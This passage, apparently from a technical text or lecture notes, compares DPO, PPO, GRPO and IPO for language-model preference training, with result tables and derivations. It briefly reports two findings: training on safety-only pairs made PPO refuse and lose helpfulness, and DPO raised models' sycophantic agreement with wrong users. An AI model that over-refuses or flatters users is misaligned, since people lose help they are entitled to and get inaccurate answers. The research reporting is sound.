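With the last change, the reference model slowly follows the policy. After each update,

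$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\, \theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\, \theta$$

where $\alpha$ is slightly below 1. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a frozen reference model ties the policy too closely to the SFT model on hard tasks, where it has to change a lot. It follows that their best version of PPO no longer optimises the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, since that objective has a fixed reference model.

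Poor tuning can explain weak PPO results on code, but it made little difference to dialogue in these experiments. Even baseline PPO scored 0.706 on dialogue, while DPO scored 0.611 in the same set-up.

### Dialogue and safety

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues used the Anthropic conversations on which Rafailov and colleagues had failed to get a usable PPO model. They compared DPO and PPO with iterative DPO, which uses a learned reward model to judge responses. Iterative DPO scored 0.678, between DPO's 0.611 and PPO's 0.718.

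These scores probably overstate PPO's performance a little, because the reward model used for scoring may share biases with the one used in training. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, which rated PPO's replies above the dataset's preferred answers 57% of the time and DPO's 55%. When GPT-4 compared the two directly on 100 prompts, PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and the rest were ties. The sampling error on that 12-point lead is about 16 points either way. Human judges preferred PPO in 45% of comparisons and DPO in 29%, but PPO's lead over iterative DPO was small, at 38% to 33%.

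The difference between the methods is clearer in the safety experiment. SafeRLHF is a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons, labelled for helpfulness and safety. If both answers in a pair were safe, Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful one as preferred; otherwise, they marked the safer one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already been fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and scored the results with evaluation models released by SafeRLHF's creators.

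| Training | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harm (lower is better) | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after more SFT, on safe answers | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
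| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after more SFT, on safe answers | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness, and it remained less helpful than even the model trained only on Alpaca. Both methods used a learned reward model and newly generated answers, so neither can explain the difference. DPO on the fixed dataset could be safe or helpful, depending on which pairs Xu and colleagues removed, but never both. For their main comparison they chose the safest version, which was also one of the less helpful.

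PPO's results also depended on the training data. When Xu and colleagues removed the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04, compared with −2.86 for DPO on the same pairs. The remaining pairs taught the reward model only about safety, and refusing to answer is always safe. In dialogue, training on only the "helpful-base" part of the Anthropic data cut PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.602, but DPO's fell lower, to 0.544, barely above the SFT model.

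### Programming problems

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with iterative DPO on APPS at three model sizes. For DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, and each was labelled by whether it passed the tests. If none passed, a correct solution from the dataset became the preferred answer.

| Code Llama model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
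| 13 billion, introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion, introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| 7 billion, competition | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 13 billion, competition | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 34 billion, competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

PPO's advantage over SFT grew with model size. At 7 billion parameters, PPO was slightly worse than SFT at every difficulty level. Iterative DPO was worse than SFT throughout.

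The methods differed most on CodeContests, a harder collection of problems. The 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem and could submit ten of those that passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the SFT model, 3.2% for iterative DPO and none for DPO. After one pass through the data, the DPO model was producing many meaningless fragments of code. PPO also beat the previous record of 16.4%, held by DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode.

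### How far the coding results reach

PPO's rewards on both coding tasks came from real test results. These experiments are therefore strong evidence for reinforcement learning with a reliable reward, but no evidence for training a reward model.

The DPO runs were also far from the best use of DPO. On CodeContests, the correct and incorrect programs came from the dataset, so the model was learning from code unlike its own. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch in a separate test on APPS. Starting from a 13-billion-parameter model without SFT, DPO solved 0.24% of the problems, compared with 12.8% when it started from the SFT model, which was closer to the data. The same change of starting model raised PPO's score only from 13.8% to 15.1%. This sensitivity is a real weakness of DPO, but the zero on CodeContests reflects badly matched pairs rather than the best DPO can do.

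The tuning was uneven too. For DPO, Xu and colleagues varied the batch size, kept one learning rate and tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2. Tang and colleagues had found that the best values for summarisation were between about 1 and 10. On code, Xu and colleagues ran PPO for 16 passes and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. They stopped DPO after one pass because the model had already deteriorated.

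Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, used DPO to improve a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on APPS. The model wrote both programs in each preference pair, one that passed all the tests and one that failed at least one. DPO raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 15.4% to 16.3%, with gains on the harder problems and a small loss on the introductory ones. A related recipe, with more problems and machine-written tests, reached 19.1% after several rounds. The single round of DPO made no difference on a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench. The gains were modest, and Jiao and colleagues did not run PPO, but the results show that DPO need not damage a coding model.

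*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned reward instead of true test results, which makes it the better test of classical RLHF on code. The researchers ran all the methods in one code base, from the same 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, and evaluated them on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and on 160 harder problems from LeetCode contests.

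| Method | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.2% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 78.4% | 23.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 78.1% | 23.8% |
| PPO, one answer per prompt | 78.1% | 25.2% |
| PPO, several answers per prompt | 80.2% | 29.8% |
| BOND | 80.8% | 30.0% |

Ordinary PPO solved only three or four more LeetCode problems than DPO and did not beat it on HumanEval. PPO with several answers per prompt solved about 11 more LeetCode problems than DPO. Part of its advantage may come from unlabelled prompts, since PPO trained on 1,000 LeetCode problems and the preference pairs covered 400. BOND did equally well without PPO, by sampling several answers, using the reward model to select the best and training the policy to imitate it. This suggests that much of the gain comes from generating and scoring many answers, and less from how PPO updates the policy.

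Zhang and colleagues also found that a learned reward need not be worse than a true one. On Ape210K, a set of Chinese primary-school maths problems, PPO reached 84.1% with a reward model and 82.1% with a program that checked the final answer.

*Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues in favour of DPO that rule-based rewards are too coarse, because they give a program with one syntax error the same score as a program full of them, while DPO's implicit reward can distinguish the two. The objection is reasonable, but Xu and colleagues got their best coding results with an even coarser reward of either 10 or 0.

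### Comparisons on newer models

Later comparisons used different models, tasks and rewards. In most of them, reinforcement learning still outperforms DPO trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. The gap largely disappears when DPO also trains on newly generated answers.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) make the broadest comparison on a fixed set in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, PPO and GRPO, which has no value model. All three methods used the same reward model and about 7,500 prompts. For DPO, the starting model wrote the answers once, before training. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks, mostly of chat, writing and knowledge, for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

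| Starting model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT | 28.3 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after SFT | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after SFT | 36.2 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after SFT | 32.0 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no SFT | 3.4 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no SFT | 11.9 | 21.6 | 8.3 | 33.5 |

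After SFT, PPO beat DPO by 2 to 5.5 points, and GRPO beat DPO by 5 to 6. The order was the same for versions that reasoned before answering. PPO failed badly on the Qwen model without SFT, which ended up worse than it started. GRPO, which has no value model, had no such failure, so reinforcement learning does not seem to need a value model to outperform DPO. *GRPO-λ* (2025) credits RLOO, which also has no value model, with large improvements over both DPO and PPO, especially when it can sample many answers.

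Some of the gap may be due to different settings. Bhaskar and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO but a KL coefficient of 0.001 for PPO and GRPO, which probably let the reinforcement-learning runs move much further from the starting model.

On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, the Llama-3.1-8B SFT model scored 50.5%. Further training with DPO raised this to 51.4%, while PPO lowered it to 42.0% and GRPO to 36.8%. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drops to the reward model, which is bad at detecting whether an answer obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas". Meta also found DPO stronger than PPO on this test when it trained Llama 3. On the Qwen-Instruct model, though, PPO and GRPO scored slightly higher than DPO. RL can therefore make a model worse at something the reward model assesses poorly, even as the average score rises.

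The ranking also varies with the model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) measures how often DPO and a reward-based baseline each beat the original instruction-tuned model on Anthropic's dialogue data, excluding ties. After SFT, DPO won 82.0% of these comparisons on a Qwen model and the baseline won 73.8%. On a Gemma model, DPO won 54.2% and the baseline 75.9%. Without the SFT stage, DPO did worse than the baseline on both models and slightly worse than no further training. The two methods were not compared directly with each other, so the percentages give only a rough ranking.

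Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) gave DPO the same access to fresh answers as GRPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. At every step of their online DPO, a reward model paired the best and worst of several new chat answers. For maths, a program identified correct and incorrect answers. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Before | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
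|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge) | 27.3 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Chat (Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge) | 27.8 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 |

GRPO beat offline DPO on every test, which is consistent with the case for reinforcement learning. It matched online DPO in maths, did worse on one chat test and did better on the other, so the DPO loss itself did not cause offline DPO's weaker results in these runs. For chat, however, online DPO uses a reward model, which the original DPO method removes.

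## The case that data matter more than the algorithm

Many builders of open models think the choice between DPO and PPO matters less than advocates of either method suppose. Lambert, who has worked on several of the models below, considers the base model (the network before any fine-tuning) and the preference data much more important than the algorithm. Researchers can test this by changing one of the three at a time.

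### Four factors compared

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran such a test on Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the unlabelled prompts that PPO trains on. They scored each model on 11 benchmarks, grouped into factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following, and averaged the six category scores.

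Ivison and colleagues compared 14 public datasets by running DPO on each. The SFT model's average score was 56.8 before DPO and between 51.5 and 61.0 after it, depending on the dataset. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which AI models both wrote and rated the answers. It raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3 and instruction-following from 44.2 to 52.8. No dataset changed the factual knowledge score by as much as a point. The worst dataset was the 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for one of two anonymous models' answers. It cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, and the researchers infer that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

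Larger datasets were not reliably better. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, scored 58.0, while Anthropic's dialogue data, with 159,000, scored 58.1. In HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, raters score qualities such as helpfulness separately, and the answer with the higher average is treated as the preferred one. When Ivison and colleagues used UltraFeedback's single overall rating instead, the score fell from 61.0 to 60.3.

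They then compared DPO and PPO on five of the datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both methods and at most 61,000 pairs from each dataset.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | PPO's lead in coding | PPO's lead in truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 0.5 | −2.7 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 | 1.7 | −2.0 |
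| Nectar (AI-generated) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 6.6 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

PPO had the higher average on every dataset, but its mean lead over DPO was only 0.7 points. The best and worst datasets were 6.3 points apart under either algorithm.

The differences were larger on some tasks than on average. PPO led DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 1.3 in reasoning and 3.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which did less damage under PPO than under DPO. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to work through maths problems step by step, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

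Comparing 6.3 points with 0.7 overstates the case for data, because the larger figure includes Chatbot Arena, a dataset that few developers would choose for a safe assistant. Without it, the spread between datasets under DPO is 4.3 points. On UltraFeedback, the dataset a careful developer would pick, PPO leads DPO by 1.2 points, or by 1.8 when the reward model has 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

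The larger reward model helped mostly in maths. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it raised PPO's score from 53% to 58%. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set, PPO reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. But adding maths and coding prompts to the general mix did not raise the overall average. Better reward models did not always produce better policies either. When Ivison and colleagues trained the smaller reward model on more datasets, its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

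They rank data quality first, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The base model is not in this ranking, but their last set of runs suggests that it belongs near the top. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 61.3 after SFT alone, slightly above the best DPO version of the larger Llama 2 model. DPO raised it to 64.1, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 65.8. (Ivison and colleagues write at one point that DPO beat PPO on Llama 3, but their scores show the reverse.)

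*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies DPO to eight models and keeps each model's settings the same across datasets. This is a fair way to compare datasets, but it can't show whether data matter more than the algorithm, because the algorithm is always DPO.

### Learning from the contrast between two answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a model can improve by learning from the *delta*, the difference in quality between two answers, even when both are worse than what it could write itself. They found that improving preference data by collecting better answers, usually from a stronger model, is therefore often unnecessary.

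One simple experiment counted the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer before further training. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it used 81.1 and made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference cut the number to 1.1, while pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged. DPO had taught the model to use more or fewer headings, depending on which was preferred, and when more were preferred it used far more than either example contained.

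Geng and colleagues based their main experiment on the recipe in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the report on a successor to Tülu 2. Lambert and colleagues had gathered answers from many strong models and used GPT-4o to rate them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model but replaced all the answers. A small model wrote each preferred answer, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected answer. The larger model's answer always counted as the better one, so the answers did not need rating.

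| Training after SFT | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| DPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| DPO, Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| DPO, original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the original one. Its preferred answers came from a Qwen model that scores 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the SFT model. Even answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scores 45.8, helped when paired with worse ones. Always preferring the larger model's answer gave the same choice as GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of the pairs.

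Training a model to imitate weak answers can make it worse. Geng and colleagues removed answers from UltraFeedback that came from models about as good as Llama 3 or better. SFT on the remaining preferred answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

To find out how large the gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers should be, Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The preferred answers had to be roughly as good as the SFT model's own, but making them better added little. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the trained model worse. In those pairs even the rejected answers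 were much better than the model's own, so they suspect that it was learning to avoid good answers.

They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. A student with weights $\theta$ gives an input $x$ the label 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$. Two teachers, with weight vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ of length 1, label random inputs as 0 or 1. The student learns to prefer the first teacher's label, $y_c$, to the second's, $y_r$. For each input, training moves the student's weights in the direction

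$$\nabla_\theta \big[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big] = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

This is zero when the teachers agree, and its average over normally distributed inputs is proportional to $\theta_c - \theta_r$. Let $\theta^*$ be the perfect classifier, also of length 1, and $\alpha$ the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and $\theta^*$. The average step moves the student towards $\theta^*$ by an amount proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate. For example, teachers with $\alpha$ of 0.3 and 0.1 label about 60% and 53% of inputs correctly, but training on their disagreements still moves a student that is right 70% of the time towards the perfect classifier, on average.

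The step also contains the teachers' errors, which could reinforce the student's own. This is unlikely when there are many dimensions, because unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, but training has to stop before the student learns too many of the teachers' errors. The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO's, so it explains why contrast can help but doesn't guarantee that DPO will.

Delta learning supports the view that carefully chosen data can replace expensive data. It also shows that the algorithm matters in one respect, since DPO could learn from pairs whose preferred answers made the model worse when used for SFT. Geng and colleagues mainly compare DPO with SFT, so they leave open whether PPO would gain more from the same pairs.

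The Allen Institute for AI later used delta learning in Olmo 3. For the reasoning version, the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. On a trial version of the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT on the preferred answers lowered the average score on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. SFT lowered the score even though the model that wrote the preferred answers scores 83.2 on these tests. *Olmo 3* suggests that this happened because the trial model had already learned from better examples.

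Pairs made this way can also teach unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often models agree with users who are wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more of this agreement than DPO on pairs that a GPT model had judged. So a dataset that matches an expensive one on benchmarks may still differ from it in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

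### What released models use

Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. For DPO, Lambert and colleagues used about 354,000 preference pairs and a length-normalised version that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. Olmo 3 uses the same order for Think, its reasoning version, and Instruct, which answers directly. Its reinforcement learning uses a form of GRPO without a KL penalty, and an AI judge scores answers that a program can't check.

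| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | Average (slightly different tests) | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
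| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Following instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

In Tülu 3, DPO produced most of the improvement after SFT, accounting for 4.1 of the 4.5 points gained by the smallest model and all 3.6 gained by the middle one. But it also lowered the smallest model's safety score from 93.1 to 87.2 and made the largest model worse at maths, though reinforcement learning later more than made up the loss in maths.

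A year later, reinforcement learning contributed much more, accounting for 35 of the 50 points that Olmo 3.1 Instruct gained in competition maths after SFT. DPO still produced the improvement in chat, and reinforcement learning reversed part of it. When the Olmo team later extended the Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, its IFBench score rose to 68.1 and its maths score to 78.1, but its chat score fell to 69.1, the same as after SFT.

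These figures can't show which method is better, because each stage builds on the previous one and uses its own data. For a closer comparison, the Olmo team ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the SFT and DPO versions of the 7-billion-parameter Think model.

| Training | Average of ten tests | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
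| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

DPO alone and reinforcement learning alone gave similar averages, and the 0.8-point difference means little because each result comes from a single run. Combining the two methods gave the best average. Reinforcement learning was clearly better at teaching the model to follow instructions, which it rewarded directly. The training data also differed, as DPO used answers from Qwen models while reinforcement learning scored the model's own answers.

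Some developers do without reinforcement learning. SmolLM 3, a small open model, had SFT and then DPO on reasoning traces, the text in which a model works towards an answer. Liquid AI makes LFM2, a family of models small enough to run on phones. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), they go through SFT, then direct training on about 700,000 conversations, and finally a stage that merges the weights of several trained versions. For each prompt, the SFT model writes five answers, a panel of language models scores them along with existing answers, and the best and worst form a pair. The developers set $\beta$ to 5, but their loss is also length-normalised, so for a 200-token answer this is equivalent to 0.025 in ordinary DPO. (Lambert's lecture also lists a final round of RLVR for LFM2, which is not among the three stages in the company's report.)

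Lambert describes one offline training stage for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 that combines DPO with binary classifier optimisation, a method that learns from single answers marked as good or bad. This stage optimises the model directly on the data, but still depends on a separate reward model to score that data beforehand.

Two reports from 2026 show how varied the use of DPO has become. *Thomson* describes a model with no separate SFT stage. It has two rounds of DPO before reinforcement learning, the first on a broad mixture of tasks and the second on long research tasks that require tools. Where a task needs it, the developers add an SFT term to the DPO loss. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes online DPO with a reward model that estimates the probability $p$ that one answer beats the other. With $m$ for the margin, weighting both outcomes gives the loss

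$$-\,p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m)$$

When $p$ is 0.55, this loss is lowest at a margin of 0.2, so training on a near tie gives the model only a slight preference. The developers used this stage partly to stop the model from producing answers that never ended, and reduced the rate of such answers to 3.8%.

### Why adoption is weak evidence

Lambert judges that DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, partly because it uses a fixed dataset. The dataset's coverage limits what the model can learn and, together with $\beta$, determines how far the policy ends up from the reference model. Online reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps sampling new answers, and developers can adjust the KL penalty during the run. Lambert finds DPO most useful in recipes like Olmo's, where the training data come from many teacher models, and suspects that it adds less in cleaner recipes.

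This is compatible with his view that data matter more. Laboratories competing for the best model may have base models and data of similar quality, in which case even a small advantage from the algorithm can decide the outcome. For a team with mediocre data, the same advantage would hardly matter.

Much of the evidence that data matter more than the algorithm comes from four projects that the Allen Institute for AI took part in: Ivison and colleagues' study, the work on delta learning, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. These projects share researchers, code and datasets, so their results are less independent than those of four unrelated projects would be, and they may apply best to recipes built in the same way.

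The leading closed laboratories disclose too little to show whether data or the algorithm matters more. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail in 2022, but companies now usually describe their methods only in general terms. OpenAI said that it had used users' clicks as a reward in training the withdrawn GPT-4o update, but one reward is only a small part of how a model is trained. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released their post-training data. Without that data and results for the methods a company rejected, outsiders can't tell how much of a model's quality comes from its algorithm.

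Developers also choose methods for reasons other than quality, so their choices are weak evidence of which method performs better. Lambert and colleagues used DPO for Tülu 3 because it was simple and efficient, and did not pursue more resource-intensive experiments with PPO. Liquid AI chose direct training as a good compromise between capability and speed of development. Some large companies adopted PPO before DPO was available as an alternative. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO more than a year before DPO was published.

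## Does direct training over-fit to one-sided preference data?

Preference datasets usually record one judgement per pair of answers, so they show which answer won but not how many people would have agreed. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that this makes DPO prone to over-fitting. If one answer in a pair always wins, the reference model has no effect on the policy that minimises the DPO loss, whatever the value of $\beta$. They proposed IPO as a remedy. Their argument is mathematically correct, but they tested it only on toy problems, and later experiments on language models give it mixed support.

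### Why $\beta$ stops working

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two rewards is then $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of the preference. Putting this gap into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In one example, the reference model gives answers A and B each with probability 0.5, and $\beta$ is large, at 10. If 80% of people prefer A, the best policy gives A with probability 0.53, which is close to the reference model. That probability rises to 0.61 at 99% agreement and 0.72 at 99.99%. If everyone prefers A, the odds of preferring A to B are infinite, and so is any positive power of them, so the best policy never gives B for any finite $\beta$.

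A pair of answers with a single label always looks unanimous, even though people rarely all prefer the same answer. If 80% of people prefer A, a single label will show a 100% preference for A or, in one case out of five, for B. Even with three labels, all of them agree 52% of the time. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that some public datasets have two answers and one label for each prompt. On such data, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is independent of the reference model.

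Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to a choice that DPO shares with classical RLHF. They wrote both as cases of one general objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\Psi$ is the log-odds, this objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. Log-odds rise steeply near 100%, so raising a win rate from 99% to 99.3% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

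### How a reward model can help

The same argument applies to RLHF in principle, because a reward model that fitted one-sided labels perfectly would also need infinite reward gaps. In practice, developers regularise reward models and stop training early, so the gaps stay finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues believe that this under-fitting explains why RLHF may be more robust. For example, if the reward model puts A ahead by 3, the best policy with $\beta$ at 10 produces A with probability 0.57, and the KL penalty works as intended.

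But developers also stop DPO early. If they stop when the margin on this pair is 3, the policy also gives A with probability 0.57. A reward model therefore protects the policy from over-fitting only if it fits the labels less closely than DPO would, which depends on how long each one trains and how much it can memorise. A real model may also be unable to fit every pair as if its label were unanimous, because similar prompts with opposite labels push its shared weights in opposite directions.

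Hu and colleagues attribute the reference model's continuing influence on DPO to limits of this kind, including early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the network's capacity. They proved that such limits can break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. In a toy problem with three answers, they added the same weight penalty to both methods. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and differed more as it grew. Early stopping can thus keep DPO from reaching its extreme solution, but it can also make DPO and RLHF no longer equivalent.

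### How IPO sets a finite target

IPO replaces the log-odds with the win rate itself, so $\Psi(p) = p$. The reward of an answer becomes $w(y)$, its average win rate against answers from $\mu$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so two rewards can never differ by more than 1. Let $h$ be the gap between the two log-ratios:

$$h(y, y') = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

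For the best policy, the formula from the RLHF objective gives

$$h(y, y') = \frac{w(y) - w(y')}{\beta}$$

A policy could be trained by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, but the win rates are unknown. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that a recorded label can replace them. Let $I$ be 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. Averaged over the data, the squared error $(h - I/\beta)^2$ differs from the original squared difference only by a constant. The proof relies on $h$ being a difference of two terms, one for each answer, and on both answers coming from the same distribution.

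Each recorded pair counts twice, once in each order. The winner comes first with $I = 1$, and the loser comes first with $I = 0$. Averaging the two errors gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $h$ is now the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. The loss is lowest when this gap is $1/(2\beta)$. (This $\beta$ is the $\tau$ of the original IPO loss, half the $\beta$ that gives a target margin of 1.)

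With two answers and a uniform reference model, the best policies give the winner these probabilities:

| $\beta$ | DPO, 80% of people prefer the winner | DPO, winner always wins | IPO, 80% prefer the winner | IPO, winner always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With $\beta$ at 1, mistaking an 80% preference for a unanimous one raises the probability that DPO gives the preferred answer from 0.80 to 1, but raises IPO's only from 0.57 to 0.62. IPO can still become extreme when $\beta$ is small. When Hu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.00001, both DPO and IPO gave all the probability to the most preferred answer.

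### The toy experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained policies that consisted of three numbers, one score for each of three possible answers. In their first dataset, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO ended up always giving A, for every $\beta$ they tried, whereas IPO stayed near the reference model when $\beta$ was large. With a uniform reference model and $\beta$ at 1, the IPO loss is lowest when the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

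They next tested an answer that never wins. They report that DPO drove its probability to zero for every $\beta$, while IPO lowered it gradually, depending on $\beta$. This case is much more common in practice, because in a dataset with one pair per prompt, no rejected answer ever wins.

However, the dataset listed in the paper can't have produced this result. It contains only two comparisons, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. C appears in neither, so neither loss function would change its score. The conclusion does hold for an answer that has lost at least once and never won, because DPO can always lower the loss by making that answer less likely.

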